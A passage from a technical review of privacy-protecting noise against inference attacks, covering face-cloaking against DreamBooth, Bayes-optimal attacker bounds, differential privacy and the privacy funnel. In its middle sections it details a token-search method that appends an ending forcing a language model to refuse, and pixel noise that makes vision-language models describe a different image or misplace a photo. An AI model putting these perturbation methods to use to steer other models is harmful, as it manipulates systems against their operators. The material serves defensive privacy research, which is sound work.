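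Chen and colleagues gave the protector every advantage by assuming that the attacker used the same generator and training settings. In the table, each cell gives the share of generated portraits in which software found no face, then the similarity between any faces it did find and the real person. A high first number and a low second number mean good protection:

| Protection | Before cleaning | After image filters | After DiffPure |
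|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% / 0.44 | | |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90% / 0.19 | 30% / 0.31 | 30% / 0.50 |
| SimAC | 100% / no faces | 13% / 0.45 | 23% / 0.48 |
| DisDiff | 87% / 0.21 | 17% / 0.47 | 23% / 0.45 |
| HF-ADB | 13% / 0.45 | 10% / 0.43 | 17% / 0.45 |

After cleaning with DiffPure, which took about four seconds per photo, the generated faces were about as close a likeness as those from a model trained on unprotected photos. The filters did nearly as well, except against Anti-DreamBooth, and anyone can run them with free software. HF-ADB's noise survived cleaning better than the rest, but it gave no real protection even before cleaning.

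These figures come from 30 generated portraits of one person, so small differences between the methods mean little. A test of SimAC on a second person gave the same overall result. The share of pictures without a face fell from 97% to zero after DiffPure.

### Making a language model refuse

An attacker who wants to infer personal attributes from written posts can now use a general language model, which needs no training data about the people concerned and can identify the phrases that gave them away. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences against this attack, rewriting the text and adding an ending to it.

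The rewriting method, TRACE, uses a small language model's attention weights to find the words that matter most to the inference. It also prompts a model to explain step by step how it guessed the attribute. Another model then rewrites the revealing parts in more general terms, and the process repeats up to five times. In one example, "a bloke in Montreal" becomes "a person in a city".

The other method, RPS, leaves the user's words alone and appends a string of tokens that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. It looks for an ending that maximises

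log p(first word is "I") + 5 · log p(second word is "cannot" or "apologize")

The search replaces a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the score improves. At first it considers only the first word, "I", and it adds the second once "I" is likely enough. It needs the model's probabilities for each word but not its gradients.

Yan and colleagues also tried two attackers who suspect such an ending. One drops between 8 and 64 characters from the end of the text, and the other asks GPT-4o to remove anything that looks odd. The table shows how often two open models then inferred the right attribute, using invented posts with known answers:

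| Text given to the attacker's model | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| With the added ending | 1.7% | 0% |
| Ending added, last characters dropped | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| Ending added, text cleaned by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| Rewritten by TRACE, no ending | 20.2% | 18.5% |

Yan and colleagues are generous in calling the protection robust on the grounds that accuracy under these attacks often stays near half its original level. On both models, the added ending protected people less than rewriting alone did once GPT-4o had cleaned the text. Dropping characters barely weakened the protection against Llama3.1, perhaps because enough of the ending remained, but an attacker could easily cut more.

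An attacker can also tell from a refusal, but not from a wrong answer, that something is wrong. They can then try several cleaned versions of the post and several models, and keep any answer that isn't a refusal. For models that tend to answer regardless, Yan and colleagues search for an ending that produces a particular wrong answer instead of a refusal. This cut accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B from 57.5% to 10.3%.

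Rewriting should hold up better because it removes evidence that an attacker can't recover by cleaning the text. It also works without access to the attacker's model. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, attack accuracy fell from 71.2% to 26.7% for GPT-4o and from 68.4% to 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benefit varies by attribute, though. On Llama2-13B, TRACE cut accuracy at inferring location from 73.6% to 6.9%, but only from 51.3% to 41.3% for income. Place names are easier to make vague than hints about income, which appear across many topics.

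### Small noise against vision-language models

Vision-language models let an attacker upload a photograph and ask who or what is in it, or where it was taken. Adding a small amount of noise to the photograph can fool several of these models, if whoever is protecting the photograph has a copy of the model they want to fool.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, make a model describe a different image from the one it receives. The model turns the patches of an image into tokens, lists of numbers that its language part can read. Their attack takes a second image of the same size and adjusts the noise until each token resembles the one from the same position in that second image. They tried this on 469 pairs of images with the open model Qwen3-VL:

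| Noise budget | Model says the new object is present | Model reports only the new object |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

Success in the last column requires the model to name the new object, confirm that it is present and deny that the original object is present. On video, noise of 1/255, which changes each pixel by at most one brightness step, achieved this for 35.9% of clips.

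A protector usually doesn't need to make the model give a chosen description, because any wrong answer about the private attribute is enough. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested both goals on four open models, with a larger noise budget of about 13/255. The noise changed the meaning of the description for at least 93% of images on every model, but it produced a chosen description between 2% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. The attack crafted the noise using only the vision encoder, the part that reads the image, which contains between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. A protector could therefore do the same with fairly little computation.

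A real protector would need at least these budgets, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out the requirements that the noise work on other models and survive compression or resizing. According to their survey of earlier attacks, noise meant to transfer between models usually has a budget of 8/255 to 16/255.

### Hiding where a photo was taken

Hiding a photo's location is the best-tested case of protective noise transferring to closed models. *GeoShield* (2025) claims to be the first to use adversarial noise for this purpose against powerful vision-language models. It aims to disrupt the features that reveal a place without changing the rest of the image's meaning.

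Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that noise added directly to pixels transfers poorly, because each pixel can change only slightly and the usual substitute models capture little geographic information. Their method runs the photo through a diffusion model and alters the model's compressed version of it. As a substitute they use GeoCLIP, which was trained to match photos with GPS coordinates. The resulting changes are hard to see but have no fixed limit per pixel.

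They compared their method with *GeoShield* and with M-Attack, a general attack that crafts pixel noise on several substitutes at once. The photos were everyday pictures, including selfies. Each cell gives the share of photos that the model placed within 1 km of the right spot, then within 25 km:

| Protection | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% / 59.3% | 19.4% / 56.8% | 18.2% / 61.1% |
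| M-Attack | 8.3% / 32.6% | 10.5% / 39.7% | 13.8% / 40.9% |
| *GeoShield* | 10.0% / 48.2% | 17.1% / 50.9% | 14.9% / 56.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.3% / 33.2% | 2.3% / 35.6% | 3.0% / 46.4% |

So the noise transfers, but it works much less reliably than white-box noise does on open models. The newest method is clearly best at hiding a street address. At 25 km, M-Attack did slightly better than the newest method on GPT-5 and clearly better on Gemini, although Wang and colleagues say that their method consistently wins at this distance. None of the methods hides the wider region very well. With the newest one, the three models still placed 74% to 86% of photos within 200 km of the true location.

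Purifying the photos with DiffPure weakened the protection, but shrinking and compressing them, as social networks do, didn't. On a subset of the photos that were easiest to locate, protection raised GPT-5's average error from 20 km to 194 km, and DiffPure brought it down to 50 km. For Claude Opus 4.5, the error rose from 17 km to 135 km with protection and fell to 43 km after DiffPure.

Wang and colleagues conclude that substantial protection remains, which is partly true for exact addresses. After purification, GPT-5 placed 3% of the protected photos within 1 km, compared with 20% of the unprotected ones. Claude recovered more of its accuracy, rising from zero to 13%. Purification also blurs details that the attacker needs, so it can make an exact address harder to find even in unprotected photos. The researchers suggest including a model of purification when crafting the noise, but leave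 this for later work.

All three closed models in the table date from 2025, and attackers will keep getting better ones. *Not Where You Think* (2026) argues that noise tuned to particular models may soon be outdated for this reason, and edits the content of the picture instead. Wang and colleagues offer a similar edit as an option, in which a diffusion model completely redraws the houses, trees and plants. On photos whose state the models had identified correctly before the edit, GPT-5 named the right state for only 53% afterwards and Gemini for 27%. The country was much harder to hide, and GPT-5 still named it correctly for 93%.

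Redrawing removes some of the evidence, so even a better model can't recover that evidence from the photo alone. But the photo then shows a house and garden that were never there. It may still work as a selfie but be useless for selling the house.

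## How much noise stops every possible attacker

Researchers tested AttriGuard, MemGuard and the face cloaks against particular attackers, and later attackers defeated MemGuard and the cloaks. A limit that holds for every attacker must hold for the best possible one, who knows exactly how the protector draws the noise. More noise can give less privacy against that attacker, and noise that fools a classifier every time may hide nothing from them.

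### The best attacker's accuracy

*Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who knows how common each value of the private attribute is and how likely each value is to produce any given published record. On seeing a record, this attacker guesses the most probable value, so no classifier can be right more often on average.

Suppose the attribute has two equally common values. Let P₀(y) and P₁(y) be the probabilities that members of the two groups publish the record y. The best guess is always the group with the higher probability, so the attacker's accuracy is

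½ · Σ max( P₀(y), P₁(y) )

where the sum covers every possible record. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. The probabilities in each group add up to 1, so this becomes

best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV, where TV = ½ · Σ |P₀(y) − P₁(y)|

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when both groups publish every record equally often and 1 when no record could come from both. Noise therefore stops every attacker only if it makes the two distributions identical.

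Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also show that processing the data after publication can't help the best attacker. Purification, robust training and newer models can bring a real attacker closer to the best attacker's accuracy but never above it.

When one value of an attribute is more common than the other, accuracy can understate what an attacker learns. Suppose one person in ten has the rarer value, and a public bit agrees with the attribute 80% of the time. The best attacker always guesses the common value and is right 90% of the time, with or without the bit. But when the bit indicates the rare value, the probability that the person has it rises from 10% to 31%, which could matter a lot to that person.

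### Flipping one public bit

Now make the two values equally common again, and suppose the protector flips the public bit with probability q before publishing it. An attacker who doesn't know about the flipping takes the bit at face value and is right with probability

0.8 · (1 − q) + 0.2 · q = 0.8 − 0.6q

An attacker who knows q can also guess the opposite of what the bit indicates, which is right with probability 0.2 + 0.6q, and picks whichever guess is more likely to be right. The formula gives the same answer, since TV here is 0.6 · |1 − 2q|.

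| Probability of a flip, q | Unaware attacker | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 35% | 65% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

At q = 1 the noise is at its maximum and the unaware attacker performs very badly, yet the published bit carries as much information as it did without noise. Protection is strongest at q = ½, where the published bit is random, like a fair coin toss, and therefore useless to everyone.

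Always flipping can still work if only some people do it. If half the population uses a tool that always flips the bit, and the attacker can't tell which half, the published bits look the same as they would at q = ½. But an attacker who can detect the tool's users gets back to 80%.

Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) prove in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* that if a fixed change never turns two different inputs into the same output, the changed data contains exactly as much information as the original. This is the general rule behind the last row. They study language models split between a user's device, which runs the first layers, and a server, which receives the resulting numbers and may try to recover the user's words. One kind of defence, which adds a learned change to those numbers, cut the accuracy of the attacker it was trained against to about 50%, but a newly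 trained attacker recovered more than 85% of the words.

An attacker's knowledge of how the protector draws the noise matters less when the noise only blurs the evidence instead of reversing it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives the best possible attacker's success rate for Gaussian noise. If two records are an L2 distance a apart and every entry receives noise with standard deviation σ, the attacker tells them apart with probability Φ(a/(2σ)). For a = 1, that is 84% at σ = 0.5, 69% at σ = 1 and 54% at σ = 5. More noise always lowers this probability, but no finite amount brings it down to 50%, the rate of random guessing.

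*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) measured how much knowing the noise level helps an attacker who infers from brain recordings whether someone is asleep or awake. At most, it raised the attacker's accuracy, averaged over the two states, from 79.9% to 81.7%.

A single bit is also easier to protect than a whole profile. Suppose a profile has 25 bits, each agreeing with the attribute 80% of the time independently of the others. If each bit is flipped with probability q = 0.25, it agrees only 65% of the time, but an attacker who takes a majority vote over all 25 is right 94% of the time. Limiting that attacker to 65% would take a q of about 0.44, so the more data a person publishes, the closer to random each item has to be.

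### What AttriGuard's noise leaves behind

The people in the AttriGuard experiment had rated 23.2 apps on average, so emptying every profile would take an average of 23.2 changes per person. The best attacker could then only guess the most common city, but the data would be useless for recommendations. The AttriGuard paper doesn't state this limit, but it follows from the formula's requirement that all groups publish identical data.

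Emptying profiles hides the city only if everyone does it. If people in one city care more about privacy than people elsewhere, an empty profile is evidence of living there. Replacing each profile with a randomly chosen person's would also hide the city, but would take up to about 46 changes, because it means removing the old ratings and adding new ones.

AttriGuard needed 3 to 4 changes against the particular classifiers it was tested on. The best possible attacker is at least as accurate as any real one, so stopping it could take more changes. An ideal method might stop every attacker with fewer than 23 changes, but nobody seems to have calculated how many it would need.

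An attacker may be able to undo part of AttriGuard's noise. Suppose a user lets the software add up to four ratings but not change or remove any, and a profile grows from 23 ratings to 27. An attacker who has the software can remove every possible set of up to four ratings from the published profile, which gives 20,854 candidate originals, then run the software on each and keep those that produce the published profile. This would take about two days per user at the speed reported for logistic regression. Several candidates might match, and nobody has published a test of this attack, but four added ratings clearly hide much less than the size of the search space suggests.

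Deleted ratings are far harder to recover. With 10,000 apps and five possible scores, there are more than a billion ways to fill in just two missing ratings.

### Noise as a game

A protector can also choose the noise with the best attacker in mind from the start. Shokri and colleagues did this for location data in 2012, and *AttriGuard* extends their method to attributes in an appendix before rejecting it as impractical. The protector chooses f(y|x), the probability of publishing y when the true data is x, for every possible pair. If Pr(s, x) is the share of people with attribute s and data x, the problem is to

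minimise Σ_y max_s Σ_x Pr(s, x) · f(y|x)

subject to a limit on the average utility loss. The quantity to minimise is exactly the best attacker's accuracy. Replacing each maximum with a new variable that must be at least as large as every option turns this into a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve well when it is small.

In the single-bit example, very little noise is enough to stop every possible attacker. With a budget of b expected changes per person, up to ½, the best attacker's accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6b. Replacing each person's bit with a coin toss uses a budget of ½ and lowers that accuracy to 50%. Publishing a 0 for everyone, the one-bit version of deleting the profile, has the same effect at the same budget.

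The problem is far too large to solve for profiles. With only 100 apps and six possible entries for each, there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles and 6²⁰⁰ pairs of profiles, a number with 156 digits. The method works for locations because a location is a single item.

Approximations lose the guarantee. The clustering method in AttriGuard's comparison changed the data so much that its utility loss was never low at any setting. Huang and colleagues' method, GAP, instead trains one network to alter the data and another to act as the attacker. Chen and colleagues defeated GAP, among other defences, by training a new classifier on protected motion-sensor data.

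### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy avoids the need to know who has which attribute. It requires that any two true records x and z could have produced the same published record y with similar probability:

Pr(y | x) ≤ e^ε · Pr(y | z)

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not a noise budget, so a smaller ε means more noise. If the bit is flipped with probability q, a published 1 has probability 1 − q when the true bit is 1 and q when it is 0. The ratio (1 − q)/q must equal e^ε, so q = 1/(1 + e^ε). Flipping a quarter of the bits gives a ratio of 3 and an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. Flipping bits at random in this way is called randomised response. Warner proposed it in 1965 so that people could answer embarrassing survey questions and still deny any particular answer.

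Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that, with two equally likely secrets, no attacker can be right more often than e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and that some methods reach this limit exactly. At ε = ln 3 the limit is 75%, which is the best attacker's accuracy at guessing the true bit. That attacker's accuracy on the private attribute is only 65%, because the bit is an imperfect clue to it.

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) similarly uses the best attacker's error to bound the risk of attribute inference under differential privacy. Its bounds were tighter than earlier ones at every noise level tested.

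Protecting a whole profile this way takes a lot of noise. For a user who has rated 23 apps, flipping a quarter of 10,000 yes-or-no entries changes 2,500 of them. Even that guarantees very little, because the privacy parameters for each entry add up. If two users' profiles differ in 46 entries, the combined ε is about 50, which allows the best attacker to tell them apart almost perfectly. Other schemes add less noise, but the one in AttriGuard's comparison still needed far more than AttriGuard did.

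Mixing people's data together can reduce the noise needed. In *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model*, Su, Cheng and Wang (2025) consider n users who each add local noise and send the result through a trusted shuffler. The best attacker then picks out a given user's message with probability at most e^ε/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 users at ε = ln 3. Shuffling suits anonymous surveys, but it can't protect ratings that people post under their own names.

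### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, measure both privacy and usefulness by mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If S is the private attribute, X the true public data and Y the published version, the protector should

minimise I(S; Y), subject to I(X; Y) ≥ R

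where R is the amount of information about the true data that has to survive. They prove that a small I(S; Y) limits what any attacker can gain, although the limit is loose. For the bit with a quarter flipped, it allows a gain of 60 percentage points over guessing, and the true gain is 15.

The funnel can favour quite different noise from local differential privacy. The table compares flipping with withholding the bit at random, set so that both keep the same information about it:

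| Method | Bits kept about the public bit | Bits revealed about the attribute | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the true bit | 1 | 0.28 | 80% |
| Flip it 25% of the time | 0.19 | 0.07 | 65% |
| Withhold it 81% of the time | 0.19 | 0.05 | 56% |

Withholding is better on average, but the 19% whose true bit is published get no protection. It also violates local differential privacy at every ε, because a published 1 can come only from a true 1.

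The funnel problem isn't convex, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. Makhdoumi and colleagues use a greedy method that starts with the true data and repeatedly merges two published values into one. Each merge is the one that removes the most information about the private attribute while keeping at least R bits about the public data.

Merging can sometimes hide the attribute completely and still leave something useful. Suppose three newspapers have equal numbers of readers, and 80%, 50% and 20% of their respective readers are left-wing. The protector publishes only whether each person reads the 50% paper or one of the other two. Half the people in each group are left-wing, so the published data reveals nothing about anyone's politics. It still keeps 0.92 of the original 1.58 bits about what they read. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls this perfect privacy.

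Deleting everything therefore stops every attacker, but it isn't always necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that a release with no leakage can keep at most the information in the public data that the attribute doesn't explain. In the newspaper example that limit is 1.40 bits, but the most any such release can keep is 0.92 bits. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (2026) shows when a release can reach the limit.

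The protector would have to know the readership figures exactly. If the outer papers' readers were really 80% and 30% left-wing, the merged groups would no longer match and some information would leak. With 10,000 apps and 25 cities, nobody could estimate the probabilities well enough to guarantee perfect privacy.

### Whether the stronger guarantee is worth its cost

Jia and Gong object that game-theoretic noise is too hard to compute, and that differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee than people need and loses too much utility in doing so. The second objection is partly persuasive, because someone who wants to hide their city doesn't need to hide every rating.

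In the single-bit example, a weaker guarantee needs less noise but depends on an assumption about how often the bit matches the private attribute. Suppose the protector wants to hold every attacker to 65% accuracy on the attribute. If the bit agrees with the attribute 80% of the time, flipping 25% of the bits is enough. A protector who knows nothing about this link has to assume that the bit might equal the attribute, and must flip 35%. If the protector assumes 80% agreement but the bit matches the attribute perfectly, flipping 25% lets the attacker reach 75%.

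AttriGuard needs so few changes because it makes the stronger assumption that the attacker's classifier behaves like its own.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues agree that differential privacy is often too strict, but they relax it while still assuming the best possible attacker. Their measure averages over the records that might be published, whereas differential privacy must hold even for the most revealing one. This permits less noise, though the measure is still difficult to compute for long profiles.

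No method helps when the useful fact is also the private one. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) considers data that goes to both a legitimate analyst and an adversary. If both want the average, anything that improves the analyst's conclusions tends to help the adversary too.

Repeated publication also weakens the protection. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026), the noise limits how much each release can reveal about a secret. These limits add up, so 100 releases can reveal up to 100 times as much as one. If someone publishes the same bit 25 times, with an independent 25% chance of it being flipped each time, a majority vote almost always recovers it, and the attacker can again infer the attribute with nearly 80% accuracy. Drawing the noise once and reusing it, as MemGuard does, avoids this.

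### Estimating the limit from data

Even if the best attacker is impossible to compute, its error can sometimes be estimated. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) does so for defences against website fingerprinting, using a classifier that gives each new example the label of its nearest neighbour. With two labels and unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour error of e means that the best possible error is at least

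(1 − √(1 − 2e)) / 2

If the nearest-neighbour classifier has an error rate of 30%, no attacker who uses the same features can have an error rate below about 18%. With a finite sample, this limit is only an estimate, and an attacker who finds better features can beat it. Estimating it is still a more demanding test of a defence than trying a few classifiers, and AttriGuard would be a good candidate for this test.

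Noorbakhsh and colleagues made a more recent attempt to connect noise to a limit on every attacker. Their defence squeezes the numbers for each word through a narrow layer, so that some information has to be lost. The table shows the share of word pieces that a newly trained attacker recovered, then the model's perplexity, which rises as its predictions get worse:

| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical notes | Legal cases |
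|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% / 33 | 85.1% / 17 | 94.7% / 10 |
| Small random noise | 64.9% / 75 | 61.1% / 32 | 85.8% / 17 |
| Large random noise | 10.9% / 7,580 | 19.9% / 16,316 | 43.9% / 2,636 |
| Narrow layer | 63.4% / 90 | 53.7% / 60 | 53.8% / 12 |

(The random noise follows a Laplace distribution. The paper's own comparison gives the narrow layer about 51% on all three, but those are the scores of the attacker it trained against. The figures here come from its fuller results.)

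Random noise strong enough to stop the attacker makes the model useless. The narrow layer is clearly better on legal cases, but about as good as small random noise on airline reviews.

The researchers' limit on any attacker's chance of recovering a word piece is (I + 1) divided by the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, where I is the number of bits the data reveals about that word piece. With 32,000 word pieces the logarithm is about 15, so if the data revealed 2 bits, no attacker could have more than a 20% chance. But the narrowest layer they tested passes on 256 numbers per word piece. Even at one bit per number, the layer can carry 256 bits, which puts the limit far above 100%. The layer's width therefore guarantees no protection at these sizes, and the evidence that it protects anyone comes from the attacks the researchers tried.
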